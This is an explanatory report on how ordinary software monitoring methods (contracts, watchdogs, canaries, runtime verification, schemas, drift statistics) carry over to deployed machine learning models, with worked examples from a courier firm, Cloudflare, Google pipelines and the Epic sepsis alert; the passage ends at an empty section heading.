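# Integrating and monitoring deployed machine learning models, and which software monitoring methods carry over

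## How software components are monitored, and what changes when a component is learned

A deployed machine learning model is one component of a larger software system. Other components gather its inputs, call it and act on its output. For example, a delivery app shows a customer an arrival time, a hospital's record system alerts a nurse, or a car slows down. The people who run these systems monitor them in operation, mostly with methods taken from ordinary software. Those methods are good at catching programs that crash, stall or run out of memory, but a model can return wrong answers for months without any of these failures. Whether a method works on a model depends on what the method checks.

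In this report, a learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. A monitor is any mechanism that observes a running component and reports or acts when some condition no longer holds.

### Components and their contracts

A software component is a unit that one team can build and another can install without knowing how it works inside. The second team depends entirely on a statement of what the component needs and what it delivers. A specification is such a statement made precise enough to check. The best-known form of specification is the contract, which Bertrand Meyer made central to the design of the programming language Eiffel. *Applying “Design by Contract”*, a paper by Meyer, defines reliability as correctness and robustness together, and proposes improving it by building components on carefully designed contracts.

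A contract is between a client, the code that makes a call, and a supplier, the code that serves it. The precondition states what the client must make true before the call. The postcondition states what the supplier guarantees afterwards if the precondition held. An invariant applies to the whole component and must hold between any two calls. For a bank account's withdrawal operation, the precondition could be that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance, and the postcondition that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. The account's invariant could be that the balance never falls below zero. Each clause is a true-or-false expression over the arguments and the current state, which a machine can evaluate at run time. The clauses also determine which code has to be fixed. In Eiffel, a false precondition is the client's error, and a false postcondition after a valid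 call is the supplier's.

### The conventional tools

The simplest monitor is an assertion, a line of code that evaluates one such expression at one point in the program and either halts the program or writes to a log if the result is false. An assertion in the withdrawal code catches a negative balance as soon as it occurs. Assertions cover only the conditions that a programmer thought of and could write down.

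A watchdog timer is a countdown, often in separate hardware, that the main program must reset regularly. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the machine. The watchdog receives only the reset signal, so it works regardless of the program's purpose, but it can't detect wrong results from a program that keeps resetting it on time.

Services that answer requests over a network produce many more signals. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's guidance for the engineers who run its services, singles out four. Latency is the time a request takes. Traffic is the demand on the system, which for a website is usually the number of requests per second. Errors are the rate at which requests fail. Saturation is how full the service is, especially its scarcest resource. Average latency can hide slow requests. A service with a mean of 100 milliseconds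 can easily take five seconds over 1% of its requests, so Google's engineers count how many requests fall in each range of latency.

Google's definition of an error includes a request that returns the wrong content with HTTP 200, the code for success. Explicit failures are easy to count at the load balancer, the machine that spreads requests over servers, but Google says that only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content. These tests work because somebody knows beforehand what the right content is.

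Any of these signals can trigger an alarm when there is no fault, called a false alarm, or fail to trigger one when there is a fault, called a miss. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm. A lower threshold usually reduces misses and shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, sometimes many more. At Bigtable, Google's storage service, so many alarms once fired without needing action that the team spent its days sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. The team recovered by disabling all email alerts and temporarily loosening its latency target.

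Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new binaries or configurations trigger a majority of the company's incidents. In a canary release, engineers therefore apply a change to a small part of the service for a limited time and compare that part, the canary, with the rest, the control. Suppose the new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is only about 1%, but comparing the two versions' error rates still exposes the defect. The engineers then roll back to the earlier version. Some firms automate this step. According to *Canary Release*, the company IMVU pioneered automatic rollback when a business metric shows a statistically significant regression. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

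The comparison needs a definition of acceptable behaviour for each metric, strict enough to catch bad versions but loose enough to let good ones through. It also needs time. Error codes accumulate within minutes, but an A/B test, which compares two versions by their effect on users, can need days of data to reach statistical significance. Operators want a canary to finish in minutes or hours, which may be too short to detect a problem in a component that mainly fails by giving worse answers.

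A circuit breaker deals with faults in a component that others depend on. It wraps calls to that component and counts failures such as errors and timeouts. When the count passes a set number, the breaker opens, and further calls return at once without reaching the faulty component. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and closes again if the call succeeds. In the meantime, the caller gets a fallback, which may be a stored result, an earlier version, a simpler program, a refusal, a person or, on an aircraft, a backup controller. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), an account of repairs at a company that carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, a service that cannot read its new data should "fail stale" by carrying on with the last good data. If there is none, it should either "fail open" and let traffic through with reduced function, or "fail close" and stop,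 whichever does less damage.

### Runtime verification on two short traces

An assertion tests a single moment, but many requirements concern the order of events. Runtime verification checks the sequence of events in a running system, called its trace, against a formally stated property. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) defines the monitor as a small state machine with a set of states *S*, a set of events *E*, an initial state, a transition function σ: *S* × *E* → *S* that gives the next state for each state and event, and a function γ that assigns a verdict to every state.

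Take the property "every request is answered before the next request". The only events are *request* and *answer*, and three states are enough:

| State | Next state after a request | Next state after an answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (initial) | Waiting | Idle | satisfied |
| Waiting | Broken | Idle | undecided |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | violated |

On the trace *request, answer, request, answer*, the machine moves through Waiting, Idle, Waiting and Idle, and its verdicts are undecided, satisfied, undecided and satisfied. On the trace *request, request, answer*, it moves to Waiting and then to Broken, where it stays even after the answer arrives, so its verdicts are undecided, violated and violated. The detection delay is zero because the verdict changes on the event that breaks the rule.

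A "violated" verdict is final, but "satisfied" covers only the trace so far, and two requests in a row would change it to "violated". If the server hangs after a request and no more events arrive, the verdict stays undecided forever because the machine has no clock. Adding a watchdog, or a deadline that enters the trace as an event, solves this problem.

When two clients use the server, a request from the first followed by one from the second drives the machine into Broken. This is a false alarm, because neither client has broken the rule. Shen and colleagues avoid it by slicing the trace, so that each client, file or other object has its own copy of the machine. One of their properties concerns programs that check a file's permissions and open it later, which gives an attacker time to swap the file. The alarm is justified only if the program checks and opens the same file. They checked 73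 specifications of this kind while running 290,133 unit tests in 1,463 open-source projects, and their tool helped them find 121 bugs. They had reported 93 of these to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. So the method finds real faults, at least where somebody can write the property down.

The request-and-answer property contains nothing about the content of the answers. A server that replies "seven" to every request passes.

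### What a learned component lacks

Suppose the server holds a model that estimates how many minutes a bicycle courier will need for a delivery, given the distance, the hour and the weather. All the tools above still work, but none of them checks whether the estimate is accurate. An assertion can check that the estimate is a positive number, the watchdog can check that the program is running, and a dashboard can plot the latency.

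There is a formula for the correct new balance after a withdrawal, but nobody can write a postcondition that fixes the correct number of minutes for a particular order. If someone could, the firm would not need the model. The firm can specify an aggregate, such as an average error below four minutes over a week, but that cannot show whether a single answer is correct. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues write that engineers can often characterise a violation straightforwardly in a conventional system, but in general cannot do so precisely in a deep learning system. Testing before release does not solve this problem. Conventional programs tend to have a well-defined space of inputs from which to draw test cases. For a network that reads images, they argue, choosing inputs that represent everything it will encounter is as hard as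 training a network that generalises perfectly.

The second missing piece is ground truth, the correct answer against which to score an output. The courier firm learns it when the courier arrives, perhaps half an hour after the estimate. Other operators wait months or never learn it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that inputs at run time come without labels, and propose monitoring surrogates, which are measurable signals that stand in for unknown correctness, such as a model's confidence or a statistic of its inputs. They collected methods from other work and ran no new experiments, and they acknowledge that the range of conditions in which the methods work is not yet fully understood. Operators who use a surrogate therefore also need to check how closely it tracks correctness, which they don't need to do with an assertion.

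A learned component also tends to fail silently, meaning that its output is wrong or getting worse but causes no error, crash or delay. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, few of which include live evaluations of monitoring. It describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety declines. Ordinary software can fail silently too, as in Google's example of wrong content returned with a success code. But this is the normal way for a learned component to fail, because a fitted function will usually return some well-formed output for any well-formed input.

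A single fault at Cloudflare caused two failures, only one of which a count of error codes would detect. The company uses a model to score each web request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make predictions, and the company refreshes this file every few minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling software at the time. In the new version, the file exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the program crashed because it had no way to handle the error, so visitors saw error pages. The old version reported no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors.

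Cloudflare afterwards required its services to check that their upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing anything. That precondition would have stopped this file, but it would not catch a well-formed file whose contents no longer mean what they meant when the model was trained.

### Two ways for the data to shift

The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of input *x* occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer *y* is to be correct for a given input. Their product is the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and the training data is a sample from it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data in training and the data in operation. Engineers call it drift when it develops over time.

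A change in either factor can change the product. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, also called concept drift, p(y|x) changes. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common and its symptoms stay the same. This generally changes both factors.

The courier firm can encounter both main forms. Suppose it extends its opening hours and the share of evening orders rises from 5% to 30%, which is a large change in p(x). If the training data included plenty of evening rides, and the model was as accurate on them as on other rides, its estimates will be as good as before. A monitor that compares current inputs with the training data will still raise an alarm, though a false one as far as accuracy is concerned.

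Now suppose the city closes a bridge. Customers order the same meals to the same addresses at the same hours, so p(x) does not change. Trips across the river take 15 minutes longer, so p(y|x) changes for those orders. The monitor on the inputs raises no alarm, which is a miss. A monitor on the outputs would also miss the fault, because the model keeps producing the same estimates. Only comparing those estimates with actual arrival times reveals it. The detection delay is at least one delivery, and in practice several, because a single late delivery is weak evidence of a fault.

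A change in the inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite a study of networks that find polyps in medical images, where a different clinic or different lighting significantly reduced the detection rate, and another in which skin-cancer systems failed on skin tones that were rare in the training data. An input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and a model's accuracy on such inputs is unknown until someone measures it. A model's average error depends on its error at each input, which involves p(y|x), weighted by how often that input occurs, p(x). Statistics of the inputs give information only about p(x).

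### The model inside its system

The courier firm's customers may also complain of late deliveries when the model is perfectly sound. The weather feed may have stopped updating, or the app may add the cooking time twice. Naveed and colleagues sort the places where such faults begin into five layers:

| Layer | What belongs to it | What engineers monitor there |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Collecting, validating, joining and transforming data before it reaches the model | Agreement with the stated format, completeness, freshness, drift in features, differences between training and live data |
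| Inference | The path from prepared input to output, including the choice of model version | Accuracy, calibration, drift in predictions, results for particular groups; for text generators also faithfulness, relevance and toxicity |
| Agentic | Planning, memory and the use of tools, in systems where a generative model carries out tasks of many steps | The sequence of steps as well as the result: completion, valid tool calls, safety |
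| Serving infrastructure | Computers, networks, storage and platform services | Availability, saturation, resource use, infrastructure failures |
| Application and business | The workflow that uses the outputs | User experience, task success, harm, compliance |

Conventional health metrics apply in every layer, such as the time and cost of an agent's run or the response time of the whole application. They cover the serving infrastructure almost completely but the inference layer only in part. In the agentic layer, a monitor that checks only the final response can miss an unsafe action the system took to reach a correct answer. The operator can judge whether a measurable change matters only in the application layer. A recommendation model can keep its accuracy on stored test data while its users grow less satisfied.

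Faults can also spread between layers, so an alarm may go off in a different layer from the cause. Cloudflare's outage began with database permissions, which led to a bad feature file for the model and then to error pages from the machines that carry customers' traffic. At first, only some versions of the file were bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and the engineers suspected an attack.

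The same four questions apply to a monitor at any of these layers, whether the monitored system is a hospital alert, an aircraft or a language model: what is observed, what counts as wrong, how soon does a fault show, and what happens on an alarm? Cloudflare had good answers to the first three for its error pages. Error codes are easy to count, their normal level is very low, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the company's timeline (elsewhere in his account, Prince puts the start at 11:20). The response was much slower. Engineers stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30. Prince's timeline lists no separate alarm for the zero scores.

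## Google's production pipelines: schemas and drift tests for model inputs

Unlike the duplicate rows in Cloudflare's feature file, much of the bad data that reaches a model breaks no rule that an engineer could easily have written beforehand. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe what tends to go wrong when engineers connect a model to other software. (Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that building something quickly creates later.) Though more than ten years old, the paper is still a good account of what a check on data has to catch.

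### Faults that pass an interface check

An interface check tests whether the values one component passes to another have the right type, number and range. It can miss four of the faults that Sculley and colleagues describe.

Entanglement arises because a model combines its features, so a change in one can alter the weights training gives to all the others. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the courier firm's weather supplier starts recording drizzle as rain instead of dry. When the firm retrains its model, the weight on rain will probably fall, and the weights on distance and hour may move too. An interface check would miss the change, because "rain" is a permitted value and the check looks at each field separately. One remedy is to train separate models and combine their outputs, but those models can become entangled with each other.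 Combined models work well because they make different mistakes, so improving one can make the whole system worse if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, often by reading a log. The courier firm's staffing team might use delivery estimates from the log to decide how many couriers to put on each shift. The two programs never call each other, so there is no interface where checks could run, and the model's owners can disrupt the shifts by changing the model without knowing they have done so. The shifts then affect how fast deliveries arrive, and the arrival times become training data, which creates an unintended feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service agreements, since engineers under deadline pressure will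 otherwise use whatever signal is available.

An unstable data dependency is an input from another system whose behaviour changes over time. The source may itself be a model that gets new training data, or another team may own it and update it at any time. Even improving the input can harm the model that uses it. If the input was always miscalibrated, the model has probably learned to compensate for the error, and it will start making mistakes when the other team corrects the input. An interface check would not catch the change, because the corrected values have the same type and range as before. The model's owners can protect it by freezing a copy of the input, but the copy goes stale and somebody has to maintain it.

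Glue code carries data into and out of a general-purpose machine learning package. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. The part that prepares data often grows into a tangle of joins, sampling steps and intermediate files. Each step can produce a well-formed table even if an earlier join attached the wrong restaurant's cooking times to an order. Type checks catch few such mistakes because these systems store most quantities as plain numbers. For example, a probability and its logarithm are both floating-point numbers, so a program that confuses them will run without raising an error.

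Some integration faults are easier to catch. In another of the paper's examples, a shop changes its product numbering and keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. A check that the old numbers are present would catch this immediately, if someone had remembered to require them.

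### Inferring a schema and editing it

Google built a system that generates such requirements from the data, so that nobody has to remember them all. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues describe it in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) and argue that engineers should treat data as a production asset on par with algorithms and infrastructure. In their example, a pipeline trains a new model every day on the previous day's requests. An engineer accidentally introduces a bug while tidying up some code, so that a call to another server fails and one integer feature takes the value −1 for some requests. The model keeps answering, though less accurately for those requests. The next day, those requests become training data, and the training code accepts them because −1 is a valid integer. The error persists from one model to the next until somebody finds it.

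The system's main tool is a schema, a list of the features that the data should contain and the conditions that each should meet. To create one, the system first computes summary statistics over a batch of data, such as how many records contain each feature and which values occur. From these it infers a first draft. For the courier firm, the schema might look like this after editing:

| Feature | Type | Presence | Allowed values |
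|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (km) | Number | Every record | 0 to 15 |
| Hour | Integer | Every record | 0 to 23 |
| Weather | Text | At least 95% of records | clear, rain, snow |

An engineer needs to edit the draft because it describes only the batch that produced it. If that batch came from a week in July, the draft would list "clear" and "rain" but not "snow", and the first snowfall would set off a false alarm unless an engineer who knows the city had added "snow". The draft can also be too permissive. If the first batch already contained the −1 bug, the draft would allow −1, and only a person who knows that the feature is a count would set its minimum at zero.

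From then on, the system computes the same statistics for every new batch and compares them with the schema. It reports a missing feature, a wrong type or a value outside the list, and it can suggest a schema change that would make the data valid. If "sleet" appears in the weather field because the supplier added a category, the engineer accepts the suggested change. If the value comes from a bug, the engineer fixes the data and leaves the schema alone. The system cannot distinguish the two cases, so the check depends on people reading its reports before they accept changes.

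A schema specifies what an order record has to look like, so a machine can check each record against it, even though the firm can't specify the right estimate for a delivery. This part of conventional monitoring carries over to learned components almost unchanged. The detection delay is at most the time until the next batch. If the check runs before training, the operator can hold back the bad batch and keep the previous model in service.

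The system also uses the schema to test the training code before any bad data arrives. It generates random records that satisfy the schema and runs the code on them. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of the distance. The schema above allows a distance of zero, which has no logarithm, so the test fails and exposes the code's unstated assumption that distances are positive. The engineers then have to decide whether an order can have a distance of zero. If it can, they need to fix the code. Otherwise, they need to tighten the schema.

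### Comparing training data with serving data

A model can also fail because the data it receives in production (serving data) differs from its training data, even though both satisfy the schema. Engineers call this training-serving skew. It often arises because different code prepares the two datasets. Sculley and colleagues mention a feature that is unavailable in production, so engineers have to substitute two others whenever they query the live model. The original feature and its substitutes may all have valid types and ranges but differ slightly in meaning.

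Google's system looks for several forms of skew. In feature skew, the same request has different values in training and in serving. The system detects this by logging live inputs, matching them to the corresponding training records and comparing each value. This check is close to an ordinary assertion, because the two values ought to be equal. In distribution skew, values occur with different frequencies in training and in serving, though individual records may have no counterparts to compare. A third form arises when a model scores many candidates but only some are shown. For example, a shop's model may score a hundred products and display ten. If it then trains only on those ten, its training data is a biased sample of the products it has to score.

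Frequencies are harder to compare than values because frequencies never match exactly. Monday's orders differ a little from Tuesday's, so the operator has to decide how much difference is too much. A statistician might run a significance test, which gives the probability (the p-value) of seeing a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. Zinkevich and colleagues decided against this because a test can detect smaller differences as the amount of data grows, and Google has so much data that a test would flag differences too small to matter.

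They set a threshold on a distance between the two distributions instead. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each value in the two datasets, the distance is the largest change in any single share:

d(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

An engineer can set this threshold without knowing much statistics. A limit of 0.01 means that no value's share may change by more than one percentage point. Other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, combine all the changes, but the product teams at Google found their units hard to interpret and so had trouble choosing thresholds that would avoid false alarms. The simple distance can miss changes in a feature with many possible values. If there are ten thousand values, every share is tiny, and the whole distribution can change without any one share moving by a percentage point.

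The system runs as part of TFX, Google's platform for machine learning pipelines. In 2019, hundreds of product teams were using it to check several petabytes of data a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Those figures show that schema checks could run at this scale and that many teams thought them worth running, but not how many of the alarms were justified. The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the Google Play app store, where a comparison of training and serving data exposed a silent failure in which features were missing from the serving logs. Removing this skew raised installations from the store's main page by 2% in an experiment on live users.

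### One shift, measured in two ways

Outside Google, many teams measure drift with the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. It is the sum, over all categories, of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the category's share of the reference data and *q* its share of the live data. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q* plus the one from *q* to *p*.

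Suppose that in the courier firm's training data, 50% of the trips were short, 30% were medium and 20% were long. This month, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The terms of the index are:

- short trips: (0.5 − 0.4) × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.1 × 0.223 = 0.022
- medium trips: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3/0.3) = 0
- long trips: (0.2 − 0.3) × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.1 × −0.405 = 0.041

The sum is about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift, so a monitor using those limits would not raise an alert. Google's distance for the same data is 0.1, or ten percentage points, which would raise an alert at any lower limit.

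A chi-squared test gives a very different impression. If the training shares are taken as exact, its statistic is *n* times the sum of (q − p)²/p, where *n* is the number of live records. For 100,000 records, that is 100,000 × (0.02 + 0 + 0.05) = 7,000. With three categories, anything above about 6 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table adds the result for the same shift in only 100 records, and for a much smaller shift in 100,000:

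| Live shares (%) | Records | Stability index | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 100,000 | 0.063 | 7,000 | about 10⁻¹⁵²⁰ |
| 49.5 / 30 / 20.5 | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 17.5 | 0.0002 |

The first two rows show the same shift with different amounts of data. In the last row, two shares have moved by half a percentage point, which hardly any operator would care about, yet the test still rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. That result is correct, but a firm with 100,000 orders a month doesn't need a test to know that no two months are identical.

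Neither number gives the firm any information about its accuracy. That depends on how well the model does on each kind of trip. Here are three possible models, with the average error in minutes before and after the shift:

| Error on short / medium / long trips | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 / 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 / 3 / 6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 / 3 / 2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Every row has the same stability index, 0.063, and the same p-value for a given number of records. The first model is unaffected, the second gets worse and the third gets better, but all three stay within the firm's limit of four minutes.

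The firm could make better use of the live shares. If it knows its past average error on each kind of trip, it can weight those errors by the new shares to estimate the new overall average before any arrival times come in. The estimate is good only while the error within each group stays the same, so it would miss the bridge closure, as the index would.

### What broke in one Google pipeline

How much this blind spot matters depends on what usually goes wrong. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience with continuous pipelines to examine the outages of one of the largest and oldest at Google. They classified each outage by whether its cause was related to machine learning and whether it was related to distributed computing, in which work is spread over many machines. They found that most of the outages did not centre on machine learning and had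 more to do with the distributed character of the pipeline.

Two other accounts give figures. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), lecture notes from a Stanford course, reports that the review covered 96 failures, of which 60, or about 63%, had causes not directly related to machine learning. Most of these came from an error in the program that schedules the work, or from a data pipeline that joined its sources incorrectly or used the wrong data structures. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), slides by a Google engineer, attributes 30% of the failures to causes "inherent to ML" and 40% to causes "inherent to distributed systems". The first count leaves 38% for machine learning rather than 30%, probably because "inherent" is a stricter term that excludes some failures involving machine learning. By either count, 60% to 70% of the failures could have happened in a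 pipeline without a model.

If most outages come from bad releases, overloaded servers and wrongly joined tables, then conventional monitoring with canaries, dashboards and schemas will catch a good share of them. Underwood (2021) says in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, even problems with the quality of its answers often come from the systems around it, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong serving configuration.

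The review probably understates the share of faults specific to machine learning, though nobody can say by how much, because it can include only the failures that somebody noticed. A pipeline that stops is hard to overlook, but a model that slowly gets worse may never be recorded. In slides for another talk, Underwood (2021) writes that monitoring the quality of a model is hard, and that many incidents therefore come to light first in public. The review also covers a single pipeline at a company with unusually large systems. A small firm that runs one model on one server will have fewer distributed failures.

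### Do drift alarms predict lost accuracy?

*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* claims that a large percentage of what looks like drift on a dashboard comes from internal errors, such as filling in missing values incorrectly, scaling a feature with statistics from the wrong subset of the data, or deploying the wrong version of the model. The notes give no count, but the claim fits the outage figures in the review. If it is right, drift alarms are more useful for detecting bugs than for estimating accuracy. A feature whose distribution changes overnight, just after a release, is worth investigating even if the model's performance has not dropped yet.

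Many operators also use drift alarms as a proxy for model performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, reports that engineers use drift in inputs and predictions this way when they lack the correct answers. That doesn't show that drift is a good proxy, and little testing has been done. The group's 2026 review found that, of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. These counts cover every kind of monitoring, so the evidence on drift alarms alone must be thinner still. The review lists validating proxies as one of six directions for future work.

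The Stanford notes describe a shop for which a consulting firm built a model to predict how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The company was very happy with it, but within a year the model was consistently ordering too much of some items, which spoiled, and too little of others. The inventory team corrected the predictions by hand until they were too bad to use. The people who handled the stock had noticed the errors because they could compare the predictions for each item with what customers bought. A schema would not have flagged any of those predictions, and a drift monitor on the inputs might or might not have raised an alert.

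### Alert fatigue

A drift monitor usually tests every feature, which multiplies its false alarms. Suppose it tests each of a model's 300 features once a day with a false alarm rate of 1%. The engineers can expect three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. If the features vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

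Now suppose that a harmful fault occurs on ten days of the year and the monitor catches every one. It will also raise an alarm on about 337 healthy days. An engineer who investigates on every day with an alarm will find a real fault about 3% of the time, and will reasonably stop looking well before the tenth fault. This is alert fatigue, the same problem that led the Bigtable team to switch off its email alerts. In practice, features move together, so the alarms fall on fewer days, but each of those days has many alarms.

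The operator can lower the false alarm rate to one in 100,000, which leaves about one false alarm a year, but this causes more missed changes and longer detection delays. It works only if false alarms actually occur at the stated rate. With a significance test on large batches, most alarms come from small but real changes, and adjusting the significance level doesn't identify which changes matter. A threshold on a distance between distributions at least lets engineers ignore changes smaller than a size they choose.

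Engineers can also reduce the number of alarms by monitoring fewer things. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out each feature in turn and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. Engineers can then delete the features that add almost nothing, which leaves fewer inputs that can break or set off an alarm. They also suggest checking the model's output for prediction bias by comparing the distribution of predictions with the distribution of observed outcomes. This check replaces hundreds of alarms with one, or with a handful if engineers run it separately for each region or type of customer. It is a weak test, since a model that always predicts the average can pass it, but Sculley and colleagues call it surprisingly useful. Unlike a drift test, it requires the observed outcomes.

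In *SRE for ML*, Underwood advises measuring what you would respond to. His list includes incomplete data, a changed distribution on some slice of the data and a significant change in the model's quality, as well as ordinary problems such as slow training or a model that won't load. The advice is harder to follow for drift than for the other items. An engineer restores a missing feature or rolls back a model that won't load, but when a distribution has moved by ten percentage points, the right response could be to fix a bug, retrain the model or do nothing, and the alarm doesn't show which.

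This also limits how far an operator can automate the response. Sculley and colleagues favour automatic responses because a person answering a page may be too slow. This makes sense for a broken schema, since the system can refuse the batch and continue with the last good model. Applying the same rule to drift, however, would sometimes keep an old model in service just when customers' behaviour had changed and a new one was most needed. According to Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review, existing approaches largely automate detection but leave much of the investigation and response to people.

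Operators who eventually learn whether a model's predictions were correct can check how useful their drift alarms are. They can log every alarm, wait for the outcomes, and count how often accuracy had fallen when an alarm went off and how often it fell without one. A courier firm could do this within a week. A bank that looks for fraud would have to wait longer, because its customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment, and until then it can't be sure which payments were fraudulent.

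## A hospital sepsis alert: tracking accuracy when outcomes arrive late

A hospital that predicts an illness may wait weeks for a reliable diagnosis, and its staff act on each prediction to try to prevent the illness. Its predictions are therefore harder to check than a courier firm's delivery estimates, which have little effect on delivery times and can be checked as soon as the courier arrives. Both the delay and the staff's intervention make it harder to track the accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns nurses and doctors at hundreds of American hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis.

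### How the score enters clinical work

Epic Systems sells software for hospitals to keep patients' notes, test results and orders. The company released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after fitting it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. That version is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features from the record that the software turns into a score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, set the threshold at six. Epic recommended a value between five and eight. The alert only prompts staff to check the patient, and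 a nurse or doctor still decides whether to order blood tests or start antibiotics.

Epic gave its customers an information sheet with performance figures and later said they had "complete transparency" into the model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, however, quotes University of Michigan researchers who found little public information on the model's performance and no published independent validation. One of them, Karandeep Singh, chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's health system. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* says this role made him curious about how little vendors disclosed.

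### The validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

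Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet gave figures from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. With the threshold at six, the results were as follows:

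| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised alerts in 18% of stays. It flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Clinicians were often quicker than the model. Of the 1,709 sepsis patients it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time anyway, and it flagged only 183 whose antibiotics were late or absent.

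Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. A model fitted to those labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, although its purpose is to warn them beforehand.

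Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan and varied only which of the model's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

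The model's features included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the decline down the table would occur with any model, because less data is available for early predictions. Still, a hospital dashboard that counted every prediction would have shown an excellent 0.87, even though the model was no better than chance when staff needed a warning.

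### Epic's reply and the second version

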